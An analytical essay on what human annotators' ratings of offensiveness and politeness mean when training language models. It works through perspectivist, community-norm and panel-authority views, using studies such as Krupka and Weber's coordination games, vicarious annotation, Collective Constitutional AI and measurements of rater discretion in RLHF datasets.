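Leonardelli and colleagues note as a limitation that every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data. The contest therefore didn't test whether a model can predict a stranger's reactions. A model that writes messages at work has to do this constantly, since it has no past ratings from most of its readers.

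Later work has moved towards predicting how groups react. Sirotkina trained a model on about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 US adults to predict which political and social groups will view a new image more favourably. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) find that researchers have gradually shifted from predicting one consensus label to predicting the responses of individuals and groups, and whole distributions of responses, although few models yet predict distributions directly.

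Better predictions of raters' responses would not show that every response is valid, because a model could also learn to predict that 30% of people get a certain sum wrong.

### What 0.7 describes

The label distribution also depends on whom the developer hired. Suppose everyone in the recipient's field finds the noon message acceptable and everyone else finds it rude. If three of ten raters come from the field, the share who call the message rude is 0.7. With five from the field, the share would be 0.5, and with all ten, it would be 0. A model that predicts 0.7 perfectly has in effect learned what share of the panel came from outside the field.

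Röttger and colleagues recognise this problem. They say that getting a representative distribution of responses to a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters from the population of interest, and that most datasets have far fewer.

The split by field in the example is striking, but it rests on very few people. If the three dissenting votes had fallen at random among the ten raters, there would have been a 1 in 120 chance that they came from exactly the three people in the field. That suggests a real difference between the groups, provided that the developer didn't try dozens of other groupings first. But three people are weak evidence of what a whole field thinks. Even if 70% of the people in it found the message rude, there would be about a 3% chance that three chosen at random would all find it acceptable.

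### Room for error

The most common objection to perspectivism is that if every response is valid, raters can't be wrong, even when they misread the message, click the wrong button or answer at random to finish sooner.

Perspectivists reply that they never meant to protect such answers. Plank distinguishes variation from errors, which include slips of attention. On this account, a label is wrong if it doesn't express what the rater really thinks, so raters can still make mistakes by their own standards.

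One way to find such errors is to ask the same person twice. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) recommend comparing each rater's answers with that rater's earlier ones, because removing raters who disagree with others would also remove minority opinions. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

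Even so, two different answers don't show which one was the slip, or whether the rater changed their mind. The check also misses mistakes a rater makes every time. Someone who doesn't know that "with all due respect" often introduces an insult will keep marking such messages as polite. A perspectivist could say the messages are polite *for that rater*. But once told about the phrase, the rater would probably say they had missed something.

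Another check uses control items, which are so clear that researchers assume nobody could reasonably disagree about them. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which a rater could reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". They add that the limits of reasonable disagreement are much harder to set for hate speech and other matters of social norms, and that researchers usually leave them unstated. Whoever sets these limits decides that some sincere responses don't count, and the reason for excluding them has to come from something other than the raters' responses.

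Aroyo and Welty instead compare workers with one another. They classify a worker as low quality if the worker regularly disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other worker. They first set aside the least clear sentences, so that no worker is penalized for getting a difficult batch. The three raters from the recipient's field would probably pass this test, because they agree with each other. If the developer had hired only one of them, the test might well have removed the only rater who knew the field's manners.

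Cabitza and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, and ask when it is possible at all. The available checks handle carelessness reasonably well. They are much less useful against a deeper version of the objection, which is that a careful, sincere and consistent rater can still be wrong about whether a message is rude.

A committed perspectivist can deny this and hold that "rude" always means "rude to me", or perhaps "rude to people like me". The seven and the three would then not contradict each other, just as two people don't when one finds a soup too salty and the other doesn't. But colleagues who argue about a message usually think they disagree about something. They give reasons, such as that the sender was in a hurry or that everyone in the department writes that way, and sometimes they change their minds. That would be strange if they were only reporting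 personal reactions.

The perspectivist view also gives the model little help in deciding what to write. Fleisig and colleagues observe that a system usually has to produce a single output, even when its developers have modeled many opinions. If a model is writing to someone in the recipient's field, a sensible developer will give more weight to the three raters who work there than to the overall share of 0.7. The natural reason is that these three know how people in the field treat one another, and they could be mistaken about that in a way they couldn't be about their own reactions.

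## Raters as informants about a community's norm

On the community view, "Send me the report by noon" is rude if it breaks a norm of the community in which the sender wrote it. The norm depends on the attitudes and habits of the whole community, which one rater's reaction hardly changes. A rater is therefore like a local resident whom a visitor asks about table manners. The resident may not know the customs well, or may describe their own taste instead.

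### Norms and private opinions

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has a detailed account of what such a norm consists of. Norms exist only while people collectively believe that they do. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, illustrates this by contrasting a norm with a chair. If everyone on Earth but one person died, a broken chair would still stand in its corner, but truth-telling and every other norm would be gone. Money also depends on collective acceptance, a group's shared treatment of something as having a status.

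Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and think others believe that everyone should. In an office with a norm against bare commands, an employee adds "please" because colleagues do so and would disapprove if it were missing. Bicchieri contrasts this with moral norms, which people follow regardless of what others do. "I didn't pay my dues because nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse, but a soldier can't excuse killing prisoners by pointing out that the other soldiers did it too.

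Bicchieri also separates what a person thinks people should do from what that person thinks the group believes. Many studies in social psychology have found no link between people's personal beliefs and their behavior. Behavior is more reliably linked to their beliefs about the group, and people tend to go along with what they think the group wants even if they personally oppose it.

A norm can therefore differ from the sum of private opinions. Suppose that 80 of the 100 people in an office don't mind bare commands, but all 100 think most of their colleagues do. Everyone writes "please" and takes the others' politeness as proof that they mind bare commands. On Bicchieri's account, this office has a norm against bare commands even though most of its people don't privately mind them. A newcomer who ignored the norm might get disapproving looks even from people who didn't mind.

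Psychologists call this kind of mistake pluralistic ignorance. In the mid-1980s, H. W. Perkins and A. D. Berkowitz reported that students at a small American college overestimated how much and how often other students drank. Their finding shows that people can misjudge a community they live in, but it doesn't show that any particular norm depends on such a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* does note, however, that many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular.

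In such a community, ratings depend heavily on how the question is worded. If a developer asked the 100 people in the office "Do you find this message rude?", 20 would say yes, but all 100 would say yes to "Would most people here find it rude?" The answers to the second question would be wrong about colleagues' private opinions but would be the better guide to the norm.

Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, objects that theories like Bicchieri's define norms by individuals' attitudes and preferences, and so treat the attitudes as more basic than the norms. If Lawless is right, a developer can't learn the whole norm by asking people about their attitudes, and should also look at how people in the office write and respond to messages.

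### Paying raters to match one another

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, devised a way to get raters to report a norm instead of their own opinion. The two economists define a social norm as a population's collective perception of how appropriate each possible action is. They ask people to rate actions and pay them if their rating matches the most common one in the session. A rater who approves of an unpopular action is therefore more likely to be paid for predicting the others' answers than for giving their own opinion.

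Krupka and Weber tried the method on the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide $10 with a stranger. In the standard version the player starts with all $10 and can give some away. In the "bully" version both players start with $5, and the deciding player can give money or take it. Both versions allow the same eleven final divisions.

The researchers recruited 199 people, mostly from university subject pools, to rate one version or the other without playing it. Each rater received $7 for attending, and another $5 or $10 if their rating of one randomly chosen action matched the most common rating. The four ratings ran from "very socially inappropriate", which scored −1, to "very socially appropriate", which scored 1.

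| Final division (player / stranger) | Standard version | Mean rating | Bully version | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $0 | Give $0 | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $8 / $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $6 / $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5 / $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Give or take $0 | 0.93 |
| $0 / $10 | Give $10 | 0.18 | Give $5 | 0.04 |

Raters judged taking more harshly than giving, even when both players ended up with the same amounts. Krupka and Weber then used the ratings to predict what other people would do when they played for real money. They assumed that a player values an action a by the formula

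u(a) = V(money from a) + γ × N(a)

Here V is the value the player puts on the money, N(a) is the mean rating of the action, and γ is how much the player cares about norms. An even split has a bigger advantage in appropriateness in the bully version, so more players should choose it there. Players who don't split evenly should more often keep everything, because taking only a little is no longer rated much more appropriate than taking it all.

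Krupka and Weber report that the ratings and the money together predicted how behavior changed across several versions of the game. Players were willing to give up roughly $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately. Such evidence was hard to find for politeness when ratings were treated as measurements. It still comes from people, but from how they act when money is at stake rather than from more ratings.

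However, the payment rewards agreement, and raters can agree for reasons unrelated to a norm. They would earn just as much if they all ticked the first box every time. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option partly because raters might have chosen it as an obvious way to match one another. The researchers acknowledge that the method reveals a norm only if the group has one and raters use it to guess one another's answers. Sometimes there may be no clear norm. When the player gave away all $10, 43% of raters chose "very appropriate" and 26% chose "very inappropriate".

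The method could also fail with the ten raters of the noon message. If the developer paid them to match the most common answer among the ten, the three who work in the recipient's field would have a reason to say "rude". They would correctly report what the panel thinks, but the developer would not learn what they know about the field.

### One rater and two communities

A developer can avoid this problem by telling raters which community to match. *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people change their answers when the community changes. It analyzed the responses of 155 students at an American business school, 46 of whom were born abroad. The students rated different tips on a $10 lunch bill and different arrival times for a meeting at the library, once to match a random student at the university, once to match a student born in the same country, and once to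 give their own opinion.

On average, the students born abroad personally thought a tip of 15.6% was most appropriate, but guessed 16.6% when they had to match the answers of other students at the university. Students from countries with lower tipping norms guessed about three percentage points less when matching the answers of people born in their own country than when matching those of students at the university. The same person could therefore give different correct answers to a question about tipping, depending on whose norm it concerned.

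The results for punctuality were weaker. The average differences mostly went in the expected direction, but none was statistically significant in a two-sided test. The incentive was also small, because the researchers paid only one randomly chosen student for matching.

Krupka and colleagues compared the students' guesses with travel guides and other outside sources. Students from countries where the guides listed higher tips tended to guess higher tips for their compatriots (correlation 0.40). But the guides listed 12% as the American norm, while students born in the United States put the university's norm at 16.7%. One of the guides dated from 1988, so the guides may have been out of date and the students right about the current norm.

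Raters don't need a stake in a situation to know the norm that applies to it. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in a follow-up also called *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, asked dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties to rate choices in the dictator game. All three groups reported the same norms. This is reassuring for developers, whose raters are nearly always third parties. But a third party can still belong to the community whose norm is being rated, and the risk of error is greater when raters describe a community they don't belong to.

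### Predicting what offends another group

In vicarious annotation, raters predict how members of another group would react to an item. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, used it to test how well Americans understand people with different politics. They collected 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from three news networks, including 600 about guns and 600 about abortion. Twenty people rated each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. Each rater said how offensive they found the comment and predicted how offensive members of each of the other two groups would find it.

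The researchers could then compare a group's own answers with outsiders' predictions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a version of kappa for two sets of labels. The table shows the results for what offends Democrats.

| Answers compared | General comments | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' own answers and Republicans' predictions | 0.38 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Democrats' own answers and Independents' predictions | 0.46 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
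| Republicans' predictions and Independents' predictions | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

On abortion, Republicans and Independents agreed fairly well about what would offend Democrats, but their predictions matched Democrats' own answers no better than chance. The pattern was milder in the general comments, where Democrats and Independents agreed with each other about what offends Republicans (0.49) more than either group agreed with Republicans themselves (0.37 and 0.35). Weerasooriya and colleagues warn that moderators drawn only from Democrats and Independents would agree with each other about what offends Republicans, but might not reflect what Republicans find offensive.

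The outsiders' ignorance may not explain all of this. Only six to eight people from a group rated each comment, so other members could easily have given a different majority answer. On guns, almost none of the comparisons rose above chance, even between the groups' own reactions, which makes it hard to tell misunderstanding from noise. The agreement of 0.57 is harder to attribute to noise, and it suggests that the outsiders shared a picture of Democrats that didn't match the Democrats' own answers.

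People can be unreliable informants about their own society too. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses a dataset in which Americans estimated what share of people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb about social and moral life. Fifty people rated each rule, and they agreed with one another no more than would be expected by chance. The researchers nevertheless took the most common answer for each rule as the norm. They argue that this fits the idea of a norm as a majority consensus, but concede that it overlooks the variation between raters.

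One possible reason for the disagreement is that people often overestimate how many others share their opinions, so people with different opinions give different estimates. In pluralistic ignorance, people underestimate how many others share their private view, which pushes estimates the other way. A developer who asks raters about other people can't assume that these errors cancel out. A whole country may also have no single norm about many of these rules.

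### Personal offence and cultural stereotypes

Vicarious annotation treats offence as something that varies by group. *Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) argues that offence is individual and that researchers wrongly confuse it with sexism and racism. An American is more likely than a European to take offence at a burning American flag, and only the person concerned knows how strongly they feel about it. Sexism and racism are prejudice, stereotyping or discrimination based on a personal characteristic, and Cercas Curry and colleagues hold that they depend on the culture, not on how any one reader feels.

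Cercas Curry and colleagues object to treating every rater's view as equally valid, and they base this on how stereotypes work. Individuals hold stereotypes, but groups form them together, and researchers can catalogue the ones about women that circulate in a particular society. Whether a remark draws on one of them therefore has a correct answer for that time and place. "Women need to be protected" relies on a stereotype even if every reader finds it charming, and a rater who sees no stereotype in it is mistaken. They recommend that developers ask raters whether a message refers to a stereotype about a group, and label offence separately.

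On this account, sexism differs from rudeness as the community view describes it. A bare command is rude in an office only if the people there have a norm against it. But Cercas Curry and colleagues would count a remark that repeats a stereotype as sexist even if the community saw nothing wrong with it. The stereotype exists because people in the community share certain beliefs, but their approval doesn't make the remark acceptable. Most of the community could therefore fail to recognize sexism, while it is much harder to see how most people in an office could fail to recognize what counts as rude there.

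Perspectivists deny that such questions have one correct answer. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) treat hate speech and social norms as inherently subjective, because people interpret them through their own beliefs, values and experiences. They warn that a single label can erase minority viewpoints. A perspectivist could add that people in one culture often disagree about which generalizations are stereotypes, so appealing to "the culture" may favor whoever gets to describe it.

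There is some evidence that the groups raters belong to don't explain most of the differences in their ratings. Henderson and colleagues cite an analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, gender, income and political leaning accounted for only a limited part of the variation. They also tried to use what Reddit commenters had written elsewhere to predict their verdicts on a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The best accuracy in one set of tests was 71.4%, but about 70% of all verdicts were the same.

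These results are a good reason not to treat a few members of a group as speaking for all of it. The results are weaker evidence against shared norms, because people can disagree privately and still know what their community expects. Commenters on the forum give their own verdicts, and nobody asks them what most people would say.

### Who decides which raters are competent

If a rater can misreport a norm, the developer needs a way to tell who knows it. Cercas Curry and colleagues take standpoint theory to imply that raters are largely competent only within their own lived experience. They recommend hiring people with relevant experience, consulting experts such as feminist scholars and activists, and letting raters say when they lack the experience to judge an item. In their view, if a minority of raters with relevant experience disagrees with a majority without it, the developer shouldn't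 give the two sides equal weight.

As evidence, Cercas Curry and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Larimore and colleagues, which they say found white raters far less competent than Black raters at identifying anti-Black racism. A difference between two groups' ratings shows that one group is less competent only if there is some reason to trust the other. Here there is a plausible reason, since people who are targets of a stereotype have had more opportunity to learn how others express it. But Cercas Curry and colleagues admit that belonging to the targeted group is not always enough, and that developers may not even know which characteristics a competent rater needs.

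A developer could test how well raters know the politeness norms of the recipient's field instead of inferring this from their backgrounds. Raters would predict how people in the field will answer a question about a message, and the developer would survey the field and keep the raters who predicted best. This could admit an outsider who had worked with the field for years and exclude an inattentive insider. The developer would still have to decide who belongs to the field and, if its junior and senior members had different expectations, whose answers to use as the standard.

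### Seven of ten as a poll

The ten ratings of the noon message could also serve as a small opinion poll. On the measurement view, the same vote gave odds of 256 to 1 that the message was rude. In a poll, each rater is one member of a population, and the ratings estimate the share of that population who find the message rude. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for this share:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

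Here p is the share of sampled raters who called the message rude, n is the number of raters, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 40% to 89%, so the developer can't rule out that most of the community finds the message acceptable. If 21 of 30 raters had called it rude, the interval would run from about 52% to 83%, which would be reasonable evidence that most of the community finds it rude.

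The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and it assumes that the developer drew the raters at random from the community. Hired raters are rarely a random sample, and hiring more of them would narrow the interval without making the sample more representative.

The answer also depends on which community the developer means. If it is the recipient's field, the sample shrinks to three people, none of whom found the message rude. The estimate falls from 70% to 0%, with an interval from 0% to about 56%, so most of the field could still find the message rude. The other seven raters are outside that community, but they could still help as informants if they know the field well.

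More ratings can't settle which community's norm should apply. There is a strong case for using the norm of the recipient's field, because the recipient is the person who might feel slighted and will probably judge the message by the habits of colleagues. But if the sender and the recipient work for the same company in different fields, the company's norms may matter more. A developer can at least name the community in the question raters answer, since the tipping results suggest that people can adjust their answers to the community named.

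Even a perfect poll of the right community might miss the norm if it asked only for personal reactions. In the office where 80 of 100 people privately don't mind bare commands, a poll of all 100 would record their opinions exactly but not reveal the norm they all follow. To find the norm, the developer would have to ask whether people there usually send bare commands and whether they think their colleagues would object.

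## Ratings as decisions by a panel or by the developer

A developer who trains a model on "Send me the report by noon" needs a label for the message, even if nobody can establish the norm in the recipient's field. On the authority view, the ten raters can provide one by deciding the matter, much as a residents' committee decides whether to allow dogs in a building. The committee's vote settles what residents may do because of who sits on the committee and how it votes, not because it reports a fact about dogs.

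Coyne compares this role with two others. In the first, raters *extend* the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. They try to answer as the developer would, often by applying a written rule, as in prescriptive annotation. If the developer disagrees with a rating, there is no reason to keep it, because the rater was only trying to copy the developer's view.

Raters can also give the developer *evidence*, which is new information about either an independent fact, as on the measurement view, or what a community believes or prefers, as on the community view. A developer who ignored this evidence would be irrational.

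A panel's decision has *authority* when it gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks the panel is mistaken. That reason depends on who the raters are. Ratings used only as evidence that a message is rude give the developer a reason to believe it is rude, and perhaps then to act on that belief. How much they matter depends on what the raters say and how likely it is to be true.

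Coyne thinks that raters have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and that the developer probably has to consent to their deciding. Being hired doesn't give a lone rater authority, in Coyne's view. Coyne compares a representative group to a "mini-legislature". One objection is that raters answer to the developer and so can't have authority over it. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies, some of which supervise the government itself. The comparison holds only if the developer leaves the raters independent, because an agency would have little authority if the government could quietly discard its rulings.

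### How the role changes the project

Coyne works out what each role implies for the way a developer runs a rating project.

| Role of the raters | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | People who judge as the developer would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Developer's gold labels, or agreement among raters | One winning label is usually enough |
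| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Agreement among raters | One winning label is usually enough |
| Give evidence about a community's preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the share who chose each answer |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

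Agreement among raters is a useful check on their work when they are all trying to identify the same thing, whether a fact or the developer's opinion. Raters who represent a divided public may disagree while doing exactly what the developer asked, so agreement is a poor check on their work.

Raters can't both extend the developer's judgment and have authority of their own, because choosing them for their agreement with the developer removes the independence that authority requires. They usually can't extend the developer's judgment and also provide evidence of an outside standard, since they can't follow both where the two differ. They can do both if the developer's own aim is to follow that standard. For example, if the developer wants messages that are polite by the habits of the recipient's field, raters who know that field are the best people to judge for the developer.

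Authority and evidence are easier to combine. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who holds that people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to be right and because jurors are chosen at random.

A developer can easily mix roles by accident. Suppose the developer in the ten-rater example wants to learn what different communities think, but first tests the raters on 20 messages it has labeled itself. It has marked six of them, all bare commands, as rude. The three raters from the recipient's field disagree with those six labels and agree with the rest, so they score 70%. If the developer drops everyone below 75%, it loses the three raters whose views it most needed, and the vote on the noon message changes from 7–3 to 7–0.

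### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022

Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, since they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. When hiring raters, they favored applicants who agreed with the researchers' labels, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement.

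Coyne cites as evidence a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne's reading is more plausible than taking that freedom as a sign of the raters' authority, because Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", which makes sense only if the crowd can be right or wrong.

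Both projects used raters in more than one role. OpenAI also asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, which matters more if raters are supposed to supply evidence. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its raters on Slack, so their ratings partly reflected the company's judgments.

Vague instructions can also lead raters to take on different roles. OpenAI asked its contractors to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whose standard to apply. One rater might apply company policy, another a personal view, and a third the standards of the wider community. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why raters so often disagree. This is a guess, but it fits the earlier finding that detailed guidelines sharply raised agreement among raters.

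Coyne is most concerned about developers who misdescribe the raters' role. A company might tell the public that representative raters made a decision when it had selected those raters for their agreement and corrected their answers. It would then appear to have passed responsibility for the model's harms to the raters, even though it had kept most of the control.

### Why offensiveness calls for evidence

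Coyne thinks raters' role should depend mainly on the kind of standard a question has. When the standard is an independent fact, such as the correct dose of a medication, raters should give evidence about that fact.

Offensiveness is different because, on Coyne's account, the standard consists of what some community believes or values. Nothing beyond those beliefs and values makes it offensive for a model to repeat an offensive word from a popular song. But for Coyne, as on the community view, raters only provide evidence of the community's attitudes and do not decide what is offensive. On this account, a rating can therefore be mistaken even though human judgment partly constitutes offensiveness.

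Authority is more suitable when reasonable people persistently disagree and neither the facts nor a shared standard can settle the question. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Who won is a fact, but whether the model should refuse is a question about what it ought to do, and Coyne thinks the public should have a say in that. For matters of style, such as an excited or neutral tone, Coyne prefers extension, partly because the company has property rights in its model and a reputation to protect.

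The noon message raises both kinds of question. Raters could be wrong about whether it is rude in the recipient's field, because that depends on the field's norms. Whether the model should write messages like it is a matter for decision. A representative panel could legitimately forbid the model to write bare commands, and the developer would then have a reason to obey, but people in the field might still find bare commands polite.

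Coyne recommends a separate rating project for each quality, which costs more than a single combined project. This approach also leaves open how much weight each quality should get when, for example, the most helpful answer is also the most offensive. Coyne suggests asking again, this time about the weights, whether the developer, the evidence or a panel should decide.

### Choosing whose votes count

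Coyne's clearest example of authority is jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. Their system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new item. The user chooses which people or groups make up the jury, and in what proportions, and the jury's predicted votes determine the result.

The verdict depends on who is on the panel, as does the share of raters who chose "rude". If the system predicts that only people outside the recipient's field will call the noon message rude, a jury of twelve with four members from the field would find it rude by eight votes to four. A jury with eight members from the field would find it not rude by the same margin.

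Gordon and colleagues justify this by pointing out that no classifier can please every user, so "we have to make a choice". Jury learning makes that choice explicit, an advantage over a majority vote among whoever happened to be hired. But the person who picks the jury holds most of the power. The system only predicts what the jurors would have said about a new item, and they don't deliberate or vote on it themselves. A developer could also try several juries and keep the one whose verdicts it liked, in which case the verdicts would in practice reflect the developer's judgment.

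### Public panels

AI companies have also asked members of the public to help write a model's rules, which lets the public influence many answers at once. In an early example from June 2023, OpenAI helped run an assembly with 1,000 US participants. According to a speech transcript from PDIS, a digital innovation office in Taiwan's government, participants ranked competing values such as honesty and harmlessness, and OpenAI responded with a report.

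A second exercise that year went further. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that developers should not be the only people who decide how a model behaves. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) recounts working with Anthropic to ask a representative group of 1,000 Americans how they wanted a model to behave. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reports that the answers became 75 principles after curation, compared with 58 in Anthropic's existing set. Anthropic then trained a new model on the public principles. Anthropic's policy memo, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, contrasts this with the usual practice, in which developers play an "outsized role" in choosing a model's values.

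OpenAI has used panels to revise its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025, it described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and the company changed it in response to some of the disagreements.

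The 2023 principles came closest to binding anyone, because they governed how Anthropic trained a model. But the organizers turned the raw answers into principles, and training one model on them did not oblige Anthropic to use them in its products. The OpenAI surveys were closer to advice, since the company decided which changes to make. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* fairly describes collective alignment as a mechanism for public feedback. On Coyne's account, the company would have to treat the decisions of a panel with authority as more than advice.

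A company's published rules may not bind the company. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a 2026 critique, points out that Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude does not govern the version deployed to the military. When the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes" in February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans. According to the critique, the constitution played no part in the dispute. A public panel that wrote such a constitution would therefore have had no say in one of the most serious decisions about the model's use.

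### A ruling that is final and a ruling that can't be wrong

If a developer agreed to accept a panel's ratings, would that make the ratings correct? The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered a similar question about courts in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He used an example from sport to reply to some legal theorists who held that the law is whatever the courts say it is.

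Players can keep score without an official by applying the scoring rule themselves, and they usually agree. If they then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, the score is in a sense whatever the scorer says, because nobody else's count can replace the official one. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer still has a duty to apply it. If a drunk scorer in a cricket match recorded a run when the batsman never moved, the run would count even though recording it was a mistake.

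Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so the scorer can't make a mistake. Players who state the score in an ordinary game are unofficially applying the same rule as the scorer, but in scorer's discretion they can only predict what the scorer will say.

The distinction means that players must sometimes record a score that is incorrect under the scoring rule. This is less puzzling given that one rule defines a run and another determines whose count goes on the board. Similarly, a developer can agree to use a panel's label in training without agreeing that the label is true.

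Hart adds that if the scorer ignores the scoring rule often enough and the players accept the rulings, they are no longer playing cricket. Similarly, if a panel began to label messages rude whenever they had an even number of words, the developer might still be bound to use the labels, but they would no longer be labels for rudeness.

The comparison with a scorer may still hold even though politeness has no rulebook as definite as the rules of cricket. *Calling Balls and Strikes* (2026) argues that even baseball umpires don't apply clear-cut rules mechanically, and that their calls also depend on shared practices and unwritten principles about how people ought to play the game. If so, an official can apply a standard that exists largely in a community's practice, which is much closer to what a politeness rater does.

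The American political philosopher John Rawls drew a related distinction between three kinds of procedure. If two people share a cake and one cuts while the other chooses, each can be sure of getting what they consider at least half. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice, because there is an independent standard for a fair result and a procedure that guarantees that result. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice, because the right result is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but no trial procedure always achieves it. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard for the result. For example, whoever wins a fair lottery is the rightful winner because the lottery was fair.

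A fair lottery resembles scorer's discretion in that nobody can show the result is wrong by comparing it with a correct one. But people can still object that somebody rigged the draw, because under pure procedural justice a result is fair only if the organizers followed the rules.

The best comparison for a rating panel depends on what the developer asks it to do. A panel that judges whether the noon message is rude in the recipient's field is like a trial, because the field's norm is a standard that the panel can get wrong. If the developer has promised to accept the verdict, the panel is also like Hart's scorer. A panel that decides what the model should write when a community is evenly divided may be closer to a lottery, if the procedure is fair. If the developer only asks raters which answer they like better, without mentioning politeness, the raters are close to playing scorer's discretion.

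Most hired raters have less power than any of these comparisons suggests. OpenAI's researchers could reject their contractors' judgments, so the contractors were more like assistants who keep a count for the official scorer.

### How much freedom raters have

Legal philosophers call this kind of freedom "discretion". *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) sets out three senses of the word that Ronald Dworkin distinguished. People may have discretion because their task takes judgment, because nobody can overturn their decision, or because the authority over them has set no standard that binds them. Dworkin called the last of these strong discretion. A sergeant who must take the five most experienced men on patrol has to use judgment, but one who may pick any five has strong discretion.

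Shiner objects that the example fits courts badly, because a court often follows its own earlier decisions rather than orders from above. It fits raters much better, because they work under someone who gives them instructions. Asking raters "Which message is more polite?" is like ordering someone to take the most experienced men, and asking "Which do you prefer?" is like ordering him to pick any five.

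In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues tried to measure how raters use their freedom. They studied two public datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF, in which people had compared pairs of model answers. They used 21 seed principles from the Collective Constitutional AI exercise as their standard, such as rejecting cruelty and being helpful. For each principle, the AI model GPT-4o judged which answer in a pair followed it better, or whether neither did.

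In 15% to 20% of the pairs, at least two principles favored different answers, so a rater had to put one principle ahead of another. In the rest, either the principles that took a side all favored the same answer, or none took a side. Buyl and colleagues called a choice arbitrary if the rater went against principles that agreed:

arbitrariness = choices against the agreed answer / all choices where the principles agreed

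Human raters did so in 28.9% of such cases in the Anthropic data. In the other dataset, the figure was 14.4% for overall preferences, 20.0% when raters judged helpfulness and 14.0% when they judged safety. Choosing at random would give 50%.

"Arbitrary" is too strong for some of these choices. The researchers were in effect scoring the raters against 21 principles that the raters had not been given. A rater who is asked only which answer is more helpful should sometimes go against principles about avoiding harm. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some of the principles, and Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that applying a principle can itself take discretion. GPT-4o's own arbitrariness was below 1% because it was compared with its own judgments.

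When principles conflicted in the Anthropic data, raters most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech. This pattern fits data that Anthropic collected to reduce harm, and random clicking would not have produced it. But no principle prevailed in every conflict, and nobody had written down the order of priority.

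The researchers trained two reward models on the Anthropic data. Both learned much of this order, ranking 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the human raters. The language models trained with those reward models ranked 71% and 44% of the pairs differently from the raters, slightly more than before the training. But Buyl and colleagues measured this by asking the language models to compare answers, so the result may not show what the models would prioritize when writing their own.

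A rater who clicks on one of two answers also gives no reasons, whereas judges usually publish theirs. Reasons help people judge whether an official is following a rule. Hart held that people show they accept a rule partly by citing it when challenged. From the click alone, a developer can't tell a careful judgment about politeness from a personal whim.

### Choices made before anyone votes

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that people construct every ground truth through a series of choices that they often don't report. These choices include which raters to use, what to observe and which labels to offer.

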